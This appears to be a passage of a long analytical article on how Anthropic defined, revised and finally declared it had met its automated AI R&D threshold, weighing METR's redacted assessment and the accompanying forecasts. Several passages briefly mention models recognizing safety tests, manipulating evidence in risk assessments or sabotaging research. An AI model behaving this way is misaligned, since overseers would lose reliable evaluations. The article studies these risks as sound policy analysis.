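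The historical baseline comes from models that exist, which makes it look firmer, but it still depends on when Anthropic decides AI's contributions became significant. Giving AI more credit for past acceleration lowers the baseline. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some index through 2024, 15 points in 2025 and 25 points in 2026, and that at least three model generations were released in 2025. If AI had little to do with the 2025 speedup, the baseline is 15, a doubling would be 30, and Anthropic has not met the threshold. If AI caused that speedup, 2025 doesn't count, the baseline falls to 10, and the 25-point gain in 2026 is more than double.

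According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that the speedup of 2025 had come from factors other than AI. That would allow the faster pace of 2025 to count toward the baseline, at least in part. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that also includes most of 2025. Someone who thought AI was already speeding up research substantially in early 2025 would want an earlier baseline, and would probably conclude that Anthropic had met the threshold sooner.

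### Why doubling productivity is not enough

A doubled pace means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which the computing power used grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as nine times as much computing power. A second year like that would multiply the gain by nine again, so at a doubled pace the gain in a single year would be about 81-fold, not 18-fold.

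New chips and data centers take time to build. If computing power therefore still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to reach the total of 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling overall progress would in this case require tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, the part that researchers, human or AI, can speed up directly.

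Anthropic also notes that doubling the pace "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, if researchers come up with twice as many ideas but have no more computing power to run experiments, they have to put off testing some of them.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of the policy, makes the difference concrete. Suppose that the pace of progress depends equally on research labor and computing power:

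progress = labor^0.5 × compute^0.5

If AI makes the researchers twice as productive and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Doubling the pace requires a fourfold increase in labor, because 4^0.5 is 2.

In the earlier illustration of Amdahl's law, an eightfold gain in coding made a team's whole job only about 1.8 times faster. In this formula, that improvement in labor would raise the pace of progress by about a third. So Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code is compatible with progress at well under twice the previous pace. The fourfold gain in output that its research staff estimated in March would be just enough to double the pace, but only if the gain applied to all research labor and the estimate was accurate, which Favaro and Clark doubted.

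The formula also applies when a company buys more chips at the same time. If AI doubled effective labor and the company doubled its computing power, progress would be twice as fast as before. But the extra chips alone would have made progress 1.41 times as fast. AI would have added only another factor of 1.41, which is less than a doubling of the pace the company could expect without AI.

The amount of labor needed for a doubling depends heavily on the exponents, which are hard to estimate. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 and compute 0.3, a doubling would take about 2.7 times as much labor. With the exponents reversed, it would take about ten times as much. The formula also leaves out that AI researchers themselves run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments.

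### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times since 2024. It did not change it in the versions left out of this table.

| RSP version | In force from | What met the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
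| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace expected without AI |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling both the pace expected without AI and the fastest extended pace observed without it |

The first RSP, published in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its threshold for autonomous AI was whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing and added a separate one for AI research. It added the new threshold because AI that sped up its own development might outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. Anthropic also saw the ability to do AI research as an early warning sign that AI could automate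 research in other fields.

Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the AI R&D threshold if it could either do the job of an entry-level "remote-only Researcher" or dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which is the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently algorithms use it. In version 2.1, Anthropic split these into separate thresholds to specify different safeguards for each, and it called the entry-level threshold AI R&D-4.

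On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a log of changes to its safety policy that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

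Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level threshold. It kept one threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would reach when it determined that a model could compress two years of progress into one. This was much harder to meet, because an AI that could do a junior researcher's job might by itself fall far short of doubling the pace of the whole field.

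Calling this only a loosening would be unfair, because Anthropic also moved one danger to another part of the policy. It had associated AI R&D-4, the threshold for junior-level automation, mainly with the risk that AI working inside the company might sabotage its research. Version 3.0 gives sabotage its own entry in the table, which covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that have at least "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic kept the automated research threshold for much faster progress. In the same version, it acknowledged that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

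Anthropic rewrote the policy for reasons that went beyond this threshold. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of experience, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It had also concluded that one developer acting alone could not keep the risk from the whole industry low.

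The first assessment under the new policy came out well below the threshold. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and Claude Opus 4.6 as far from able to fully automate the work in key fields. But full automation is a higher bar than doubling progress, so a model could be far from full automation and much closer to doubling progress.

#### Version 3.1: progress, not productivity

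Anthropic changed the February wording after five weeks. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic answered that it had meant the pace. Under the square-root formula, doubling the pace requires four times as much labor, rather than the twice as much needed to double productivity. The April version is therefore considerably harder to meet than the February version read as being about productivity.

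Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also added replacement as a separate way to meet the threshold and allowed Anthropic to count a doubling that it expected but that had not yet happened. Adding replacement probably made little practical difference, because a company that could run many copies of a model as good as its whole research staff would likely double its pace anyway.

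The less obvious change was to the baseline. Version 3.0 measured progress against the years 2018 to 2024. Those years are over and mostly predate heavy use of AI in research, so nobody had to estimate what would have happened without it. In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced them with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions. This made the threshold easier to meet if progress without AI would have slowed since 2024, for example because good ideas had become harder to find, and harder to meet if larger computing budgets would have sped it up.

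Anthropic called the April revisions minor and wrote in its log that they did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it also called the changes mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect what it had intended. The changelog's description fits the texts better, at least for the baseline.

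#### Version 3.4: the trend has to bend upward

In July, Anthropic addressed another problem with the April definition. Suppose the fastest extended pace without AI had been 10 points a year, progress without AI would now have slowed to 5, and AI was keeping it at 10. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than it used to be. Under version 3.1, this counted as a doubling. Anthropic added the historical comparison in version 3.4, so the pace would have to reach 20.

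Anthropic explained that if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes, it would most likely keep doing so and the trend would continue. For the same reason, it tightened the last condition. Version 3.1 required only that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Both changes can only make the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic conceded that the threshold, which it had defined three times in less than five months, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

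The July revision restored a feature of February's fixed 2018–2024 baseline, under which progress at the old pace would not have counted as a doubling, however much of it was due to AI. But the new historical bar is probably higher than February's. Anthropic now has to double the fastest extended pace it has seen without significant help from AI, which may include part of 2025.

Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive for dangers that come from speed, because if AI is improving no faster than before, safety researchers have about as much time between generations of models as they used to. The reasoning is less persuasive for the danger that people will lose track of the research. If AI contributed half of all progress while the overall pace stayed the same, people might understand much less of the work than they once did, and Anthropic would still not meet the threshold through acceleration.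 It would have to address that danger under the policy's separate entry for misaligned AI, which replaced the one for sabotage.

The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the models covered in the next risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the updated threshold in its account of changes to the RSP since February. Anthropic therefore judged its models by a different standard in each of its first two risk reports, so a reader can't tell how much closer the company had come to the threshold just by comparing their conclusions.

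### Did Anthropic move the line?

These revisions raise the suspicion that Anthropic moves the threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects roughly that of Anthropic and its rivals. He predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to disregard the crossing. He also expects a company to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls short of the threshold, so he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally.

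Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would have to avoid strict rules in the first place. He objects to changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold. A threshold is meant to settle in advance what a company will do, and a company in a hurry to release a model can easily persuade itself that the threshold was in the wrong place. He would like companies to honor their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to accept some real sacrifices to do so.

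He treated the July revision itself as minor, and called the new wording on AI research "harder to parse but fine". The timing looks worse, because Anthropic made the threshold stricter on 8 July, and METR later thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed even the stricter version by 15 July. The difference between the April and July definitions could therefore have mattered if progress without AI had been slowing.

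But if Anthropic revised the threshold in July to avoid meeting it, the revision didn't work for long, because four months later the company determined that it had met the revised threshold. Anthropic also gave a specific reason when it published the change, and the reason makes sense, because a definition meant to detect the start of runaway improvement should not be satisfied by progress at an unchanged pace.

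The removal of the entry-level threshold in February is a better example of what Mowshowitz describes. Anthropic had just said that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold, and the next version of the policy dropped it. The separate entry for sabotage is a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. But the public still lost an earlier and simpler signal that AI was taking over research work, because Anthropic would probably have reached the entry-level threshold well before a doubling.

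The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the definition. The board approves them after consulting the trust that can elect most of the board's members. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what it changed. These rules make it hard to change the definition secretly, but Anthropic could still change it shortly before a decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgment calls about what the wording means.

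The July definition applies to the determination of 10 November. Version 3.4, which contains that definition, was still listed as current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

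## How does the filing's wording fit the policy's definition?

The 10 November determination fits the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but Anthropic left readers to infer several of the conditions. The table shows each condition next to the filing's wording, as Zinner quotes it.

| Condition in the policy | Wording in the filing | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could replace all research staff, or the pace of progress doubles | Cites the "overall rate of progress" | Points to the pace |
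| Anthropic observes or expects the doubling | Cites "what we expect from future models" | Expected |
| The pace is at least twice both baselines | Gives no size for the acceleration | Implied |
| AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | AI "has already been accelerating our research and development" | Partly stated |
| Even greater acceleration seems likely | Not in the sentence announcing the determination | Implied |

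A doubled pace meets the threshold only if all the implied conditions also hold, so Anthropic could not honestly announce the determination while doubting one of them. But readers learn only that Anthropic expects the pace to at least double, which could mean 2.1 times the baseline or five times.

Anthropic did not say whether it met the threshold through acceleration or replacement, but only acceleration fits. In the first amendment it had described the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which leaves out replacement. The policy also lets Anthropic rely on expectations for acceleration but not for replacement. Replacement depends on whether its models could do the work of its whole research staff, and its rate of progress is not evidence that they could.

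Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which is ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic has expectations about both, so the whole basis is a forecast, or that the present rate of progress is separate evidence. Anthropic did not write that it had observed a doubling under either reading. Zinner notes that the leading indicators in Anthropic's August risk report had pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

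The filing's wording on AI's role is in one way stronger than the policy's. "Attributable to AI" sounds like a finding about the cause, whereas the policy requires only that it be plausible to attribute much of the doubling to automation. Anthropic's other statement, that AI has already been accelerating its research and development, is about the past and gives no amount, so it would be true even if AI had made research only 10% faster.

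The filing's wording is weaker on further acceleration. The policy also requires even greater acceleration to seem likely, but an investor would not learn this from the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress" alone. If Mowshowitz is right that the business plan depends on AI improving AI, it is hard to believe that Anthropic expected a single jump followed by steady progress, though a business plan is not a forecast.

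### Can a single model meet the threshold?

The policy is unclear about what meets the threshold. Replacement concerns the abilities of Anthropic's models, while acceleration concerns the pace of progress, which can only be measured across successive models. Yet in its rules on outside review, Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D", and it describes the threshold as intended to reflect that definition.

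The mismatch probably comes from the policy's history. Anthropic could test a model against the entry-level threshold it dropped in February, and it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold". Later versions of the policy defined the threshold by the pace of progress, but Anthropic still publishes a system card and gives a verdict for each model.

Such a verdict could rest on whether progress has doubled with that model at work in the company's research. It would then depend on the model's effect so far, and the company could meet the threshold before any of its models does. This matters because part of the policy's outside-review requirement applies only to reports on "highly capable" models. If Anthropic meets the threshold based on expected progress, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable".

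### The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November together with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". One day later, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold.

The card also includes outside evidence, mostly relevant to replacement. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It also judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. METR drafted this text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result.

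METR made these observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the card appeared, after testing the model and receiving some information from Anthropic. For its view of research automation at the company, METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. The text in the card is therefore a reasonable check on what the model could do in September, but a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's research was progressing in November.

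An invented example shows how the card and the filing can both be right. Suppose progress on some measure would be 10 points a year without AI, and the historical baseline is also 10, so a doubled pace is 20. Anthropic estimates that the pace with Mythos 5.2 helping in the research is 18, give or take 3. Anthropic can reasonably write that the model has not met the threshold and that the company is unsure. If Anthropic also expects its next models to raise the pace to 24, mainly because AI is doing more of the research, it expects a doubling, and the company has met the threshold.

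Someone who read only the system card would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was still below its threshold, while someone who read only the determination's headline might wrongly think that the newest Claude had doubled the pace of research or could replace the researchers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), would make the second mistake easier. It reported that the model had produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These results are impressive, but they are for particular tasks, and the threshold depends on how fast successive models improve.

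This way of reconciling the documents has a weakness, because the policy contains the words "observe or expect", and Anthropic presumably expected much the same of its future models on 9 November as on 10 November. It could judge Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold only by leaving those expectations out of its assessment of the model. A sentence in the card explaining this would have prevented most of the confusion.

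Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejected the card's verdict under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He cited METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Those figures fall on either side of two, so they fit "uncertain" better than a firm yes or no. They also describe company-wide research, and Anthropic had conceded the point for the company as a whole the day before the article appeared.

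His complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of judging models one at a time. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, that the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". If the trend itself is accelerating, every model can be in line with it while the pace doubles. Anthropic would then be comparing each model with a slightly faster recent past, and might never find one that stood out. Mowshowitz wrote that such incremental assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thought they usually led to good decisions.

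### Faster research is not the same as failing safeguards

In the risk factor, Anthropic warned that its models could improve faster than it could develop, test and put in place safeguards for them. The threshold measures only how fast capabilities improve, so meeting it does not show that safeguards have fallen behind.

Suppose each new generation of models needs new safeguards, and generations arrive every eight months at the baseline pace and every four months at a doubled pace. Safeguards that take three months to build and test will be ready in time at either pace. If they take six months, they will be ready in time at the baseline pace but two months late at the doubled pace. If they take ten months, they will be late even if research doesn't accelerate.

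The models Anthropic had in July may be a case where AI sped up development without safeguards failing. METR agreed that the risk from them was low even if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the risk could also have been low because the models were not yet capable enough to need stronger safeguards, so the case does not show that the safeguards would have kept up.

The opposite case, in which safety gets worse while the company considers itself below the threshold, is easier to find. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers) for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it, the company raised its rating of that risk, though not above "low". The gap may have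 had nothing to do with faster research, since a company can leave a hole in its safeguards however fast its research moves.

A second example is Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the same card, it found nothing unusual in the model's effect on the pace of research. Anthropic still considered the risk low, so the example shows that safety was getting worse but not that safeguards had already failed.

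Safeguards can also fall behind because a model becomes harder to test. Anthropic said its August misalignment assessment was limited partly because models might recognize tests more often than it believes, and because their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Either could make an existing safeguard much less reliable from one generation to the next, even if new generations didn't arrive any faster.

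Two months before Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that safety work needed time to catch up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that he published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The appeal suggests that he was worried about safety work falling behind, whether or not progress had doubled.

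Doubling the pace still makes the gap more likely, because it halves the time available for safety work. The outcome also depends on how much AI speeds up that work. In the example above, if AI cut the time needed for new safeguards from six months to three, they would again be ready when the next generation arrived.

But Anthropic would then rely on its models to help build and test the safeguards against those same models. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that at this threshold AI might do much of the research behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards". Gathering such evidence takes time, so safety research may gain less from AI than capabilities research does.

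### Should a forecast be enough?

The main argument for deciding on a forecast is that waiting for confirmation takes too long. If Anthropic waited a year to confirm from finished models that the pace of progress had doubled, it would already have made two years' worth of ordinary progress under safeguards designed for a slower pace. Zinner likewise argues that waiting for results can make a safety decision lag behind the work it is supposed to govern.

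Anthropic's own record strengthens this case. It recognized one acceleration only afterwards, so it has good reason not to rely on noticing the next one in time. Deciding too late is also worse than deciding too early. An early decision means spending money on security and monitoring somewhat sooner than necessary, while a late one may mean that AI has already done a great deal of research without close enough monitoring, which more monitoring afterwards cannot fully make up for.

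Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic gave no models, size or date for it. Without a date, the forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong. If the pace has not doubled by the end of 2027, Anthropic can say it expected the doubling later.

METR saw much more than the public did but could not share all of it. According to Zinner, METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason to withhold a detailed forecast, which might show rivals which methods were working, and helping them catch up would add to the race that worries Anthropic. It is a less convincing reason to withhold even a rough range and a year.

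An earlier review shows why it matters that outsiders can examine Anthropic's reasoning in public. METR examined the "very low" rating in the February risk report with access to additional non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That conclusion could still have been right, but without the review, readers would have had little besides Anthropic's own confidence to go on.

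Forecasts also give a company room to delay, so the policy's wording allows early action but cannot compel it. Anthropic based its November determination on expectations it has not disclosed. If it had made them slightly less optimistic, they could have justified waiting until spring, and outsiders could not have checked that decision any more than they can check this one.

On balance, Anthropic was right to let a forecast count, because an early-warning threshold would be of little use if the company could act only after the pace of research had doubled. But a forecast that justifies precautions inside the company is weak evidence for outsiders, and investors and governments should not treat the determination as a measurement that the pace has already doubled.

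### What changed in eight days?

Anthropic's statement on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold is odd given the policy's definition. A company meets the threshold as soon as it expects a doubling soon, so Anthropic was literally telling investors that it might soon come to expect one.

Anthropic may simply have become more confident. "May" can describe a forecast that the company considered possible but not yet likely enough to expect, and a week of further analysis could have changed that. Or Anthropic may have settled how to read its own policy. If its staff had first been asking when the doubling would show up in the data, and then concluded that the word "expect" applied, the wording would change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" without new evidence. The later version fits this second explanation well, because in it Anthropic explained that it was not relying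 on what it had observed from current models.

Another possibility is that the research staff reached their view on the threshold before 2 November and the company formally approved it only afterwards. Under the policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic *determines* that it is, so the first amendment would then have described a decision in progress.

METR's findings are a weaker explanation than their publication date of 5 November suggests. Chan and Huamani report that METR received internal data from mid-August to late October. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it must have seen the text before publication. It may well have known the main conclusions when it filed the first amendment. On 5 November those conclusions became public, and "may imminently meet" would then have looked evasive beside an outside estimate close to two.

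The share sale may also have affected the timing. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included a price range. Companies usually add one when they are about to market the shares to investors, and their lawyers want open questions settled before then. This could explain why Anthropic disclosed the determination on 10 November, but not why it reached that conclusion.

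Anthropic gave no explanation beyond the grounds in the amendment, and it did not say which of them had changed since 2 November. The company did not immediately comment when reporters asked about METR's findings on 5 November. Of the possible explanations, a new reading of the policy or a completed approval fits the two texts best. A sudden discovery about a current model fits them worst, because Anthropic explicitly said that was not the basis.

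## How much had AI sped up Anthropic's research, and who had checked?

Anthropic partly based its determination on its "overall rate of progress", and two documents from 2026 estimate how much that rate had risen. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and estimated about a factor of two. Only part of the evidence for these estimates is public.

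### The August risk report

The report was 186 pages long and covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to its production codebases. It also wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

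Anthropic pointed to leading indicators, which are signs that appear while research is speeding up, such as how much code the staff produce and how much time AI saves them on a given job. These come earlier than lagging indicators such as benchmark trends, but they are hard to convert into a pace of progress, because that requires estimating how much faster coding, for example, speeds up everything else. Benchmark trends are closer to what the policy is about.

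Anthropic also gives its models scored research tasks and compares their results with those of skilled people. The blog ai.rud.is reports that the best of these tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer separate a good model from a better one. The blog found "noticeably less conviction" behind Anthropic's "low" rating of the risk from automated research.

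According to June figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. At that rate, Claude would reach 100% in about three more months, after which the test could not measure any further improvement.

The February risk report had relied on a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it asked Anthropic for more leading indicators. In August Anthropic supplied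 some, along with a figure that was only an upper limit.

Anthropic's progress had already sped up in 2025, and the company was fairly confident that AI had not caused this. But Zinner also quotes Anthropic as calling its models "a key factor in the faster trends continuing through the coverage date", which was 15 July. Both statements can be true. For example, a new training method might speed up progress for a year and then yield few further gains. If AI has by then become good enough to help find the next improvements, progress stays fast even though AI didn't cause the initial speedup.

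### 1.97 or "less than 2"?

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which it shared with METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

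METR has a point, because "less than a factor of two" could mean 1.97 or 1.1, and anyone planning for the effects of AI on research would want to know which it was. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic can answer that its policy sets the threshold at two, so readers mainly needed to know whether the acceleration was above or below that. But Anthropic told METR that it might well be above two, and did not tell the public.

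METR found it plausible, but did not conclude, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. That is a reasonable reading of the private figures, since 1.97 came from a single indicator and Anthropic suspected that its overall estimate was a little high.

### What METR did inside Anthropic

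On 5 November, the same day as its review, METR published a much broader study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

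METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The access covered benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, according to Brinsa, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning much better than it could check Anthropic's measurements.

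The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research organization Epoch AI that puts many benchmarks on one scale. A statistical model uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so a model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. The scale can therefore still track progress after models score near the maximum on older benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

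| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | Around 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The confidence interval includes 2, but also 1.5, which would be well short of the threshold. The interval covers only statistical noise within the main analysis. The second row of the table better shows how much the estimate depends on judgment, because its figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

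The result for all developers casts the most doubt on the conclusion. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Its other explanation was that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public evidence does not settle which is right, so I would consider the 1.9 figure only alongside the 1.4.

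Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

### How much of it was due to AI?

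METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Like Anthropic, it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

People still directed the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though some researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon.

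Others at METR went further than the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Cotra had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic announced its determination four days later but based it on expectations, so the announcement did not confirm that a doubling had been observed.

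Whether the observed pace was enough depends partly on the baseline. Cotra compared it with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and found it was 1.9 times as fast, which is close to double. The policy also requires a doubling, but measures it against the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, other factors account for 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18, and the current pace is only about 1.6 times that.

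This is a strict reading of the policy, which also refers to AI plausibly explaining a "substantial" part of the doubling. That suggests Anthropic left some room for other causes. The result would also change if progress would have slowed by now without AI. Still, the arithmetic shows how two people could accept all of METR's figures and disagree about whether Anthropic had observed a doubling.

### What readers could not check

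METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

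This affects some conclusions more than others. Readers can at least argue about the AECI trend, since METR gave its range and the alternatives. But they have almost nothing to help them assess the 80%, because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to Mowshowitz, another central conclusion was that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. This matters because the threshold requires further acceleration to seem likely, but the analysis behind it is also confidential.

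Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain. More disclosure would let outsiders check the reasoning, but it might not make them more confident of the answer.

On 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The committee had asked about the redactions. White declined to provide the unredacted report, calling the missing information commercially sensitive, and conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's agreement makes it less likely that METR misunderstood what it saw, but adds little independent evidence because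 both organizations worked from the same data.

The check had other limits. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, which is a problem for any evaluator that needs a company's permission to see the evidence.

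Even so, METR's study is much better evidence than the company's own statements. Anthropic did not control METR's methods or conclusions, and METR published a less comfortable figure than the one in the August report. But this is the only such check so far, and nobody can repeat it.

### Why more code does not mean twice the progress

Much of the public discussion has been about figures such as Claude's share of new code, the amount of code per engineer and the growth of Claude's use inside the company. These show how much Anthropic's work has changed, but they don't measure how fast its models improve.

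Claude's share of the code is the weakest of the three measures. It shows who writes the code, not how much useful work gets done, and it can never exceed 100%. The share could rise from 80% to 90%, halving the amount of code engineers write themselves, without the company producing any more code. Growth in Claude's use is flawed because it measures an input. Usage can rise tenfold because agents run longer, try more approaches or fail more often.

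Code per engineer does measure output, and Anthropic says it does not reward people for producing more lines. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold rise Anthropic reported in June meant for research. If each line is as good and concise as it was before 2025, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

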